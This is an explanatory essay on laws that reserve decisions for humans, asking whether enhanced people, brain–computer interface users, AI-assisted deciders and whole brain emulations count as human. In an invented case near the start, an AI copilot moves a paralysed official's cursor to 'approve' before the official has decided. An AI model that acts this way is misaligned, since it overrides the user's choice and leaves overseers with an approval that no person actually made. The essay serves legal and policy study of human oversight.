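# Who counts as human when a decision is reserved for humans: enhanced people, brain–computer interface users, AI-assisted deciders and whole brain emulations

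## Rules that reserve decisions for humans, and the minds that test them

A human-decision rule is a law, treaty, policy or design requirement that requires a human to make a given decision, or at least to be able to change it. Such rules apply to credit scoring, police use of face recognition and the use of weapons. Few of them define "human". Their drafters had little reason to, because they could assume it would be obvious whether a decision-maker was human. Four developments weaken that assumption in different ways: drugs and implants that raise mental ability, devices that connect brains to computers, constant reliance on AI advice, and the possibility of running a person's mind on a computer.

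In an invented case, an official in a benefits agency must personally approve every decision to stop a payment. The official is paralysed and works through a brain–computer interface (BCI), which turns brain signals into commands or text. Because the signals are noisy, the manufacturer has added an AI copilot, software that infers what the user is trying to do and shares control of the cursor. The screen shows two buttons, one to approve and one to send the file back. The copilot has learned from several thousand earlier files that this official nearly always approves, so when the cursor begins to drift, the copilot moves it the rest of the way to "approve". The agency's log then shows an approval by a named official. That is accurate for most files, but for some, the copilot completed the approval before the official had made up their mind.

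### How existing rules word the requirement

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, headed *Human Oversight*, applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that "natural persons", the legal term for individual humans as opposed to companies and other legal entities, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities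 are exempt from this two-person rule where the law considers it disproportionate. The article does not specify what makes an overseer a natural person.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

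Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain "human intervention", give their point of view and contest the outcome. The article identifies human involvement mainly by contrast with automated processing, which works only as long as no human is a computer process.

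The wording of Article 22 has been under negotiation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a proposal to turn the right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, as part of the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital legislation. The campaign network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

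The two articles require different kinds of human involvement. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by the person's causal role. A person is a gate if no decision comes out until that person contributes, and a switch if the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a gate, while Article 14 requires a switch held by someone able to use it. The benefits official is a gate because no payment stops without the official's approval, and Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it becomes. Their test therefore classifies the official correctly but doesn't settle how much of the choosing the official did.

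The UK Parliament has gone further than the EU in defining human involvement in a decision, though its definition does not say who counts as human. In 2025 it enacted a replacement for Article 22 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister may also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that particular cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. In late January 2026, only this power to make regulations was in force.

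Weapons policy has the same gap. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has met for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft dated 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". It also places the duties of humanitarian law on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and rules out transferring responsibility to machines. The draft defines the weapons at some length but does not define a human.

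The arguments over later drafts concerned where the word "human" should appear. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", and to keep the assurance that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also treated human judgement and control as essential. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told delegates, according to a UN meeting transcript. In November, opposition from arms-producing countries including the United States and Russia led to a weaker agreement that left open whether any future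 measures would bind states, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The broadest statement of the principle so far came from the UK. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), commits Britain to seeking a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would rest on four guardrails: control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Control means that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham had set out the same principles that day before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, in an exchange that one of its members published as *Today's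 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The announcement does not define "human" or identify the "we" whose wishes AI should follow. This is no great fault in a political declaration about AI systems that build their successors, since everyone present was clearly human, but a treaty or statute based on the declaration would have to be more exact.

### Four kinds of mind

Enhanced people are those whose memory, attention or reasoning has risen above their own earlier level, or above the normal range, because of drugs, genetic changes or an implant. Mildly enhanced people already exist, since many people take stimulants to concentrate, with modest effects. People whose implants or altered genes put their reasoning far above the present human range are still hypothetical.

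BCIs also have a small number of users, including people with paralysis who have used implants to move cursors and write text, mostly in clinical trials. Some devices are active and act on a command the user deliberately forms, while others are reactive and respond to the brain's reaction to something shown, which can come before the user is aware of it. *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (Afina 2019) considers BCIs for military use. It describes a 2018 call by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for proposals on non-surgical interfaces that would let soldiers work with AI systems and carry signals in both directions. In Afina's example, the AI suggests a response to a warning of incoming missiles, and the user must still have time to decide whether to take it. Afina wanted the user to have an unconditional power to override the machine. That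 power protects a user who knows what they want and sees the machine doing something else, but it is less help to the benefits official, who may not notice that there was anything to override.

AI-assisted deciders are by far the most common of the four, and they need no implant. They range from a manager who glances at a ranking of job applicants to a human–AI hybrid, in which a person and an AI system are so closely coupled that their contributions to a decision are hard to separate. Baum and Laux compare a radiologist with a surgeon. The radiologist examines a mammogram and the patient's history while an AI system flags likely abnormalities, but still forms a separate judgement. The surgeon sees the structures beneath the tissue through a digital overlay, uses the system as part of their thinking, and could not have reached a judgement with the same content without it.

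A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being. Because an emulation would run on a computer, its decisions would be automated processing from start to finish on a plain reading of Article 22, even if it remembered working as a judge for thirty years. The December draft on weapons would require a choice between "individuals" and "machines", although an emulation could arguably be both.

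### Status and authorship

These cases raise two separate questions. The status question is whether the decider counts as human under the rule. The authorship question is whether the decider or a machine in substance made the decision. "Machine" here must mean something other than the decider, since otherwise an emulation would fail the authorship question by definition.

A person can clearly count as human and still not be the author of a decision. Suppose a caseworker with no implant or unusual abilities receives two hundred AI recommendations in an afternoon and confirms them all without opening a file. The caseworker is a natural person by any definition, but the decisions are nominal because the caseworker formally made them without influencing them.

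The reverse can also happen. Suppose an emulation of a retired judge reads a case file over several days with no help from any other system, changes its mind once, and gives reasons that the judge's former colleagues recognise as the judge's way of thinking. A rule that admits only living members of the human species would still exclude the emulation because of its status, however good its reasoning was.

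The case of the benefits official shows that the answers can depend on each other. If the copilot is a separate tool, the official's status as human is secure, but authorship is in doubt because the tool may have made the choice. If the copilot has become part of the official, as a supporter of such devices might argue, the doubt about authorship largely disappears, because whatever the copilot contributes, the official contributes. But the decider is then a human plus a piece of commercial software, and its status becomes hard to settle. If the drafter of a rule doesn't specify whether such a tool is part of the decider, the parties can choose whichever description suits them.

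Lawmakers and researchers have so far worked mostly on authorship. The British phrase "meaningful human involvement" concerns authorship, as do most of the abilities listed in Article 14. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar whose participants defined oversight as a "human activity" of monitoring and intervening. They held that oversight is effective only if the overseer has causal power, self-control, fitting intentions and access to information. An exhausted clerk might meet none of these conditions. An emulation might meet all four, and would then be excluded only by the word "human" in the definition, which the report does not explain.

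### The dilemma for a drafter

A drafter could fix the definition now, for example by limiting reserved decisions to people of ordinary biological make-up who work without implants. This rule would be clear and hard to evade, but it might tie reserved decisions to the abilities humans have today. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, as Byrne records it, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". If that happens, a fixed definition may exclude the people best able to follow what an AI system is doing. It would also exclude the paralysed official, with or without the copilot.

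A drafter could instead let the definition widen as new kinds of decider appear, so that anyone with a reasonable claim to be human qualifies, but then almost anything might satisfy the rule. The two-person check in Article 14, for example, is useful because two people look at the match separately. If emulations counted as natural persons, a police force could use two copies of one emulated officer, and both would probably make the same mistakes. They would belong to one lineage, meaning all the copies and later versions that descend from a single scanned person. Under a looser test that required only thinking in a recognisably human way, developers could put forward AI systems trained on human writing, and the rule would then reserve decisions for the systems it was meant to restrain.

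The proposed compromise starts from a core definition that nobody disputes and lets a named body add other kinds of decider, on stated conditions and through a procedure open to challenge. For authorship, a British minister already has a similar power to declare, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful involvement. This example also shows the weakness of the approach, because the minister could approve a token review as easily as forbid one. Those who favour a fixed definition and those who favour a flexible one disagree mainly about whether safeguards can prevent this without freezing the definition again.

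For anyone writing such a rule, or judging whether a decider has met it, the rule's purpose comes first, because a rule meant to ensure that someone answers for a decision may admit different deciders from one meant to bring human sympathy to it. The purpose then guides the choice of a test for who is human, including whether to borrow a definition of "person" from an existing statute. Next, the drafter can try the test on enhanced people, BCI users, people who rely heavily on AI, and finally emulations. Courts have already had to rule on nominal review by people who rely on AI, but there is no practice to draw on for emulations. It is sensible to write the definition, and the procedure for changing it, only after trying the test on all four groups.

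## Stating what the rule is meant to protect

Drafters cannot say which minds a human-decision rule should admit until they settle its purpose. Suppose a small country hires a foreign judge for five years to hear appeals about business licences. Its parliament can dismiss the judge, and its courts can imprison the judge for taking bribes. The judge satisfies a rule meant to ensure that somebody answers for every ruling, but arguably fails one meant to ensure that the country's own people govern themselves, although nobody doubts that the judge is human. An emulation of one of the country's former judges could also meet the first purpose while its status under the second remained unclear, because parliament might have the power to remove it from office without having decided whether it was still a member of the community.

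Rules for people who work alongside AI often don't state what they are meant to protect. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers for adding a person to an automated process in the hope of combining human flexibility with machine speed, when the result can just as easily be human slowness and machine rigidity. A person might be there to correct errors, carry responsibility or slow the process down, and the article urges regulators to choose among these roles. The choice affects who is suitable, because catching a system's errors takes expertise and time, while slowing it down takes little more than the power to withhold consent.

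### Huq's search for a justification

European law gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions, and American courts have edged towards one, as in State v. Loomis (2016). In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) asked what could justify such a right and found no general justification. He focuses on how the state uses machine learning to give individuals benefits or impose burdens on them, mostly in high-volume decisions such as welfare claims and bail, where past records make prediction possible.

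Huq points out that people shape every machine decision, because they choose the data, the features and the goal. A right to "some human element" would therefore add nothing. To have any effect, the right must require human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person. He then considers four groups of reasons for such a requirement.

Accuracy is the most obvious thing the rule might protect. American courts mostly assess it across a whole system, which is good enough if errors are acceptably rare overall. Huq thinks machines will often beat people by that standard at the predictive tasks both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which replacing judges' decisions with machine forecasts could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. Errors may fall more heavily on some racial groups than others, which he regards as a serious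 problem, but human deciders have it too.

The rule may also protect the interests of the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision for its own sake. Huq replies that a hurried official who judges a claimant's failings can be more humiliating than a machine. Some people hope for mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right.

A claimant may also have information that the machine lacks. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that human review helps people like Taylor, but argues that it may still raise the total number of errors. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer who is right 90% of the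 time re-examines them all. The reviewer reverses 45 of the 50 wrongful refusals but wrongly grants 95 of the other 950 claims, so errors rise from 50 to 100.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a statistical risk score made its predictions less accurate. He also points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. This is weaker evidence because, as Huq concedes in a note, wider differences are not necessarily errors. His argument also depends on how we weigh errors. In the invented case, if refusing a needy person is more than about twice as bad as paying someone who does not qualify, the review is worth having even though it doubles the errors.

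Huq's third group concerns the reasons and individual treatment that the state owes people whatever the outcome. He notes that officials often act without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that the reasons for a machine's decision do exist, in choices its designers made earlier. On individual treatment, governments already rely on facts about whole populations when they require seat belts, and Huq sees no general objection to making predictions about individuals in the same way.

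Huq makes a partial exception for findings about what someone did in the past. An eyewitness would probably have reported something different if the facts had been different, but a statistic about the person's group would have been the same. If courts punished people based on such statistics, good behaviour would not protect anyone, and punishment would no longer deter. Huq thinks the exception covers few current uses of machine learning, most of which are predictive.

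The last group is about wider harms. Involving a human makes state power harder to use, and Huq accepts that this might justify keeping a human in the loop for lethal drones. Officials may defer too readily to machines, but he would rather audit the machines than rely on individuals to complain. Automation may also concentrate power in governments and large companies. Huq shares that worry but doubts that scattered individuals could reverse this by asking for human review.

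Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves much of the detail to later work. He would keep machines out of decisions where the data are inadequate, where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the question is partly ethical.

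This is a strong case against giving every individual a right to a human decision, but many rules that require human decisions, such as a treaty on weapons or a duty to staff a control room, give nobody a personal claim. Huq himself calls human decisions a useful, though not essential, tool of institutional design, and the drafters of such rules use them that way.

### What counts as a better decision

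In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, endorsed Huq's conclusion. He argues that the useful comparison is between human and machine performance, and that many people might prefer an automated agency to one that leaves them waiting for years. As an example, he cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. He expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. The eBay example is limited because a benefits claimant, unlike a buyer, usually can't go elsewhere.

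The strongest reply is in Cox's *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), an Arizona State Law Journal article whose title refers to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge. Cox discusses normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do, and which can remain even when all the facts are known. This uncertainty weakens a leading argument on each side.

Defenders of human judges often say that only a human can explain how they really reached a decision. Cox imagines a judge who gives equal credence to two theories of judging, in a case that is easy under each theory but has opposite answers. Tossing a coin would be rational, but the judge could not admit it in the ruling, because under both theories a coin should not decide such a case. The published reasons would therefore be those of the theory the toss selected, and would not describe how the judge decided.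 Cox argues that published reasons can also differ from how the judge decided in less evenly balanced cases, even when the judge is conscientious.

A different difficulty for Huq and Coglianese is that a right to a better decision is little help when nobody is sure what "better" means. Cox shows that building the most plausible theory into the machine can be irrational in two ways. First, the favoured theory may permit either ruling while its rival permits only one. The machine may then choose the ruling that the rival theory forbids, even though both theories permit the other.

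Second, the theories may disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose the designer is 90% confident in a theory that makes ruling for the plaintiff a minor mistake, and 10% confident in one that makes ruling for the defendant a huge mistake. A machine that follows the first theory will always rule for the defendant. Yet if the huge mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one, that ruling is worse in expectation. Cox warns that rival theories may have no common scale, which would make this calculation impossible.

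The hypothetical benefits review raises the same problem. Whether it improves matters depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and testing cannot settle that. Huq would keep machines out of ethical questions, but he wrote before language models could draft a plausible judgment, and Cox doubts that technical limits will justify this exception for long.

Cox proposes asking how much a decider should settle at once. A conventional machine with a fixed objective settles thousands of future cases together, while a person can leave a hard question open until it arises. This is a good reason to keep such machines away from some decisions, but it does not show that the decider must be human. An enhanced person or an emulation could also leave a question open. The newer kind of AI system Cox describes could do this to some extent too, because it treats its objective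 as uncertain and asks people for guidance.

### Purposes that a better machine would not serve

Some purposes of such a rule have little to do with the quality of decisions, so better calibration does not serve them. One is to ensure that somebody can be punished or removed. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) includes accountability among the qualities that human judges have and current AI systems lack. An agency could instead hold a system's designers or managers responsible, but they may have little connection to any particular case.

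Accountability also requires control. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) found that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and warned against scapegoating them. If a reviewer would take the blame whatever they did, the threat of punishment would give them no reason to take care. A rule meant to ensure accountability must therefore require a decider who can suffer a penalty and who could have prevented the error.

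A second purpose is to have a decider who could end up in the same position as the people affected. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that those who judge should be open to judgement themselves. A juror, for example, can reflect that they might one day be the defendant. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep some decisions for humans even if machines became better by every practical measure.

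*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that exchangeable roles matter only as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. If the end is to make judges careful, for instance, audits and appeals might be enough. The reply is less persuasive if the end is mercy. The later *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) contends that exchangeable roles make mercy possible and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq's point that nobody has a right to mercy does not answer this argument, because a legal system may need judges capable of mercy even if no defendant can demand it.

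Shared fate can mean understanding a litigant's position or being exposed to the same risks, and an emulation might meet only the first requirement. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of the 2019 article holds that courts owe litigants a hearing before someone who can feel what a prison term or the loss of benefits would mean. An emulation might remember going hungry and so understand a claimant's position, yet never be at risk of hunger again. Human judges vary in exposure too, since a wealthy judge is unlikely ever to need housing assistance.

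A third purpose is to have a community governed by its own members. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson connect this with shared fate, because people who take turns judging one another rule themselves. Membership is still a separate condition, since a tourist in London is human and subject to English law but cannot sit on an English jury. For a rule with this purpose, being human is not enough, and it may not always be necessary, since a community could decide to admit an emulation as a citizen. A definition of "human" in a statute on benefits or weapons would be an odd place to make that political decision.

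The last purpose is to keep a check that is independent of AI systems. Farooqui reports the legal scholar Marcin Górski's argument that an AI judge could never be independent as a court must be, because it remains a tool of whoever programs or trains it. Independence also affects how many errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an AI system makes 2 serious errors in every 100 decisions. An unaided reviewer who catches 90% of them lets through about 2 errors in every 1,000 decisions. A second reviewer, who consults a closely related AI system at every step, does better on most files but picks up the same blind spots. This reviewer catches only 20% of the first system's errors, so 16 in every 1,000 decisions get through.

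Accuracy and independence can favour different people. If a rule is meant to secure accurate decisions, its drafter has reason to admit enhanced people whose enhancements improve their performance on the task, as well as human–AI hybrids that outperform unaided people. If the aim is an independent check, a hybrid's closeness to AI may disqualify it, however good its judgement. A drafter who wants both could have a hybrid make the first decision and someone who has not seen the AI's advice review it.

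The table compares the rule's main purposes with the four kinds of mind, on the assumption that an emulation works as its makers intend. It leaves open which test for humanness to use.

| Purpose | Enhanced person | BCI user | AI-assisted decider or hybrid | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across all cases | Favoured, if the gains carry over to the task. | Contested: noisy signals may produce a choice the user did not intend. | Contested: AI advice can reduce errors, but people may accept bad advice or reject good advice. | Contested: even a faithful emulation would repeat the original person's mistakes. |
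| A hearing and reasons | Suitable. | Contested: the user can listen and explain, but has no reasons for a choice the copilot made. | Contested: the person may only be able to repeat the system's reasons. | Contested: it could listen and reply, but claimants might not feel that anyone had heard them. |
| Restraint on the use of power | Suitable. | Suitable, unless a copilot makes approval almost effortless. | Contested: AI help lets one person approve far more cases. | Contested: operators could copy it to handle any number of cases. |
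| Someone to punish or remove | Suitable. | Contested: a penalty is unfair if the device misread the user. | Contested: the person may have had too little control to deserve blame. | Contested: an employer could remove it, but it is unclear what would punish it. |
| Shared fate | Contested: a greatly enhanced person may no longer face the hardships at issue. | Suitable. | Contested: the person is exposed to the law, but the software that shapes the choice is not. | Contested: it may remember human hardships without being exposed to them. |
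| Self-government | Contested: an enhanced citizen is still a citizen, but a rule that favoured enhancement could shut out most other citizens. | Suitable. | Contested: a member signs the decision, but a supplier's system may in effect make it. | Contested: the original person's membership may not pass to the emulation. |
| Independence from AI | Suitable, unless the enhancement is an implant that runs AI software. | Contested: a copilot may influence the very check that the user is there to provide. | Contested, and often unsuitable: the person may miss the same errors as the AI. | Contested: it need not share an AI system's blind spots, but whoever runs its computer could alter it. |

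## Choosing a test of who is human

Once the drafter knows what the rule is for, they need to choose a test for the status question, which is whether the decider counts as human. There are six possible tests: membership of the human species, existing legal status, descent from or continuity with a born human, certain capacities, a human way of thinking, and acceptance by a community. All six give the same result for an ordinary official, but their results differ for some of the following four candidates for a post in a benefits agency.

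One candidate for the post has a memory implant and can recall every file she has ever read. Another lost half of his brain to a slow disease, and over several years surgeons replaced each damaged part with a prosthesis that does the same work. A third is an emulation that engineers made by scanning a retired official's brain, and a fourth is an AI system that a company trained on one official's letters, emails and past decisions. The emulation copies the mechanism that produced an official's decisions, while the trained AI imitates the decisions.

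| Test | Who counts as human | Memory implant | Half the brain replaced | Emulation | AI trained on one person's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | A living organism of the species *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Legal status | Anyone the law already treats as a natural person | Yes | Yes | No, at present | No |
| Descent or continuity | Anyone born to humans, or continuous with someone who was | Yes | Yes | Only if scanning preserves the person | No, unless records count as a link |
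| Capacities | Anyone with certain mental abilities | Yes | Yes, if the prostheses work | Probably, if behaviour is enough; disputed if consciousness is required | Possibly, if behaviour is enough |
| Human way of thinking | Anyone whose thinking works as human thinking does | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless the thinking must be biological | No |
| Acceptance | Anyone the community treats as one of its own | Yes | Probably | Depends on the community | Depends on the community |

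### Membership of the species

The best argument for a species test is that it does not depend on ability. A tired clerk and a judge in the early stages of dementia both count as human without having to prove it. The test is also hard to evade, because no supplier can turn software into a living organism.

Two Tennessee legislators, Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, tried to write this test into state law. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) defined a natural person as an "individual living member of the species, homo sapiens" and excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine". Pody said in a Tennessee House GOP press release, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), that he wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life". That reasoning has a long history. *Artificial Intelligence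 and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) traces the American practice of reserving personhood rights for human beings to beliefs about their created nature.

Under the introduced text, the woman with the memory implant is a natural person, because only her implant is a machine. The emulation is not, because it is a software program rather than a living organism. The man with the prostheses is a harder case, because the text doesn't specify how much of a person's body can be replaced by machinery before they stop being a natural person. Epilepsy surgery suggests an answer. Surgeons treat some severe cases by removing or disconnecting one of the brain's two hemispheres, and nobody doubts that the patients are still human. It would be strange if they stopped being human because a working prosthesis replaced that hemisphere.

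In *Not Quite Like Us?*, the legal scholar Daniel Gervais (2023) rejects a DNA threshold as the test of who is human. He points out that the threshold would have to be well above 95%, because other species share at least that much of our DNA, and that someone with artificial limbs might then fail. If the test counted only the biological parts, a person whose brain surgeons had replaced with an AI machine would still have 100% human DNA, so a machine could make reserved decisions through a human body. The law on brain death offers a partial answer, since many countries treat someone whose whole brain has permanently stopped working as dead. That covers a sudden replacement but works less well for a gradual one, during which the person might never stop thinking.

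Another bill, the Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2286*, leaves unclear whether its ban on legal personhood would cover emulations. It defined a human being as "a member of the species classified as homo sapiens", without the word "living". It would have stopped public bodies from granting legal personhood to a list of things including artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, lakes, weather, animals and members of any other species. An emulation belongs to no species, so the ban would cover it only if it counted as artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, and the bill defines neither. Legilist's tracking page, *HB 2286*, listed no action after the bill's second reading on 8 January 2026.

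Critics call this kind of test chauvinism. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*, regard denying legal personhood to autonomous AI agents as, at best, "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures". Hoel (2026) opposes personhood for current AI but, in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, thinks it wrong to rule it out merely because the system runs on silicon. This objection is strongest where the law grants protections, such as a right not to suffer. A human-decision rule grants power over other people, and nobody has a basic right to decide a stranger's benefits claim. The rule's drafter must still justify the species line, but the justification can be about the people the decisions affect.

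### Existing legal status

A drafter can avoid most of these puzzles by admitting anyone the law already treats as a natural person. Officials can check this today from ordinary identity documents, and courts have centuries of practice with the category. It depends on two legal distinctions described in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), one between objects and persons, and another between natural persons and "fictional" ones such as companies.

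A rule that reserves a decision for humans needs to specify a "natural person". Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run alone. If the rule required only a "person", such a company might satisfy it with no human involved.

Tennessee's final law defines only the broader term "person", dropping the bill's earlier definitions of "human being" and "natural person". On 6 April 2026 the state senate replaced the whole of Senate Bill 837 with a clarification that "person" does not include AI, software, hardware or any type of machine (Legilist, *SB 837*). The House approved it by 93 votes to 2, and it became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*). An emulation is therefore very unlikely to be a person in Tennessee, or a natural person, which is a kind of person. But the law does not define "human"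 for state rules that require a decision by "a human".

Under section 8 of title 1 of the United States Code, which Congress added in 2002, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal statutes include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. "Include" sets a minimum, so the section guarantees the status of newborns without excluding anyone else, and it leaves open whether a whole brain emulation counts. Gervais found that state definitions from abortion law are similarly limited, because they settle when a human being begins but offer little on what makes something human.

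In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), a federal appeals court considered patent applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The court relied on a Supreme Court precedent that this word ordinarily means a human being, and it held that inventors must be "natural persons; that is, human beings". It did not need to define either phrase because nobody had argued that DABUS was human. Gervais imagines DABUS asking the court why it was not human, a question he thinks would be surprisingly hard to answer. The ruling concerned the inventor's status, not authorship, and left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance.

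An emulation's lawyer would argue that Thaler concerned a system that had never been a person. The other side would reply that people have only ever used "individual" in this sense for someone with a living body. A court looking for the word's ordinary meaning would probably side with the reply, at least until people become used to talking with emulations.

### The overbreadth problem in Ohio

A law can also disturb existing status by accident. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation. The bill would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood, declare them nonsentient, and bar them from marrying or serving as company directors or managers. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming AI, according to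 the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

The bill has not become law. A House committee held three hearings on it, the last on 13 November 2025, according to the bill's official page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline.

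Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, argue that the ban's definition of AI is too broad. It could cover an implant that uses AI to restore memory in someone with Alzheimer's disease, or an artificial limb that uses machine learning to interpret nerve signals. They ask whether such a patient would become "partly AI", and whether a veteran with a bionic limb could still marry. They accept that the drafters did not intend this, and they recommend reviewing such laws regularly as the technology changes.

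The marriage example is probably too pessimistic. The bill also defines "person" to include natural persons, and owning an AI device does not turn someone into an AI device. But the objection has some merit, because the bill defines "AI" but regulates "AI systems" without specifying where a system ends. If an implant and a brain work as one, an opponent could call the two together the system. The man with the prostheses would be more vulnerable to this argument than the woman with the memory implant.

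The bill's ownership rules create a second problem. Anyone who controls or operates an AI system is its owner, and owners must supervise systems that could affect human welfare. The man with the prostheses would therefore own half of his thinking machinery and have a legal duty to supervise it, partly by using that same machinery. A drafter can prevent both problems by adding a sentence saying that a device inside or attached to a natural person does not change that person's status.

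The emulation fits Ohio's definition even better than a chatbot does, because its whole purpose is to simulate human cognition. Under the bill, the emulation would be legally nonsentient regardless of the evidence, and whoever operates it would be its owner.

### Whether an emulation is an AI system in EU law

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that is designed to operate with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, the system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

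An emulation easily meets most of this definition. It runs on a computer, works without step-by-step instructions, and turns case files into decisions. Adaptation is optional, but an emulation that could learn would also adapt. Its objectives would be implicit in the sense that nobody wrote them down.

A court would very probably find that an emulation is an AI system, though its lawyer could dispute two words in the act's definition. The lawyer could argue that the emulation was not "designed", because engineers copied the official's mind and did not invent it. This argument is weak, because they still designed the software that runs the mind and meant it to act autonomously. The lawyer could also dispute "infers", because the act's introductory text distinguishes inference from carrying out rules that only people have defined, and programmers would have written the equations that govern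 each simulated neuron. But those equations are the same whatever the official believes, and the decisions depend on the scanned pattern of connections, which no programmer wrote.

Under Article 14, natural persons would have to be able to oversee an emulation hired for the benefits post, because the act treats AI systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. The act does not expressly prevent something from being both an AI system and a natural person. But an emulation that was both could oversee itself, so a court would have good reason to avoid that reading.

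The man with the prostheses is in a better position because, although each prosthesis may be an AI system, nobody designed him. This matters because being partly biological might not exclude him from the definition of an AI system. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that definition count even biological systems as machine-based if they provide computing capacity.

### Descent and continuity

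A third approach is to judge deciders by their origin. Someone counts as human if they were born to humans, or if an unbroken process of change connects them to someone who was. This can avoid an arbitrary cut-off for how much a person can change. The man with the prostheses woke up after every operation with the same memories and the same family, so he passes without any measurement of his brain.

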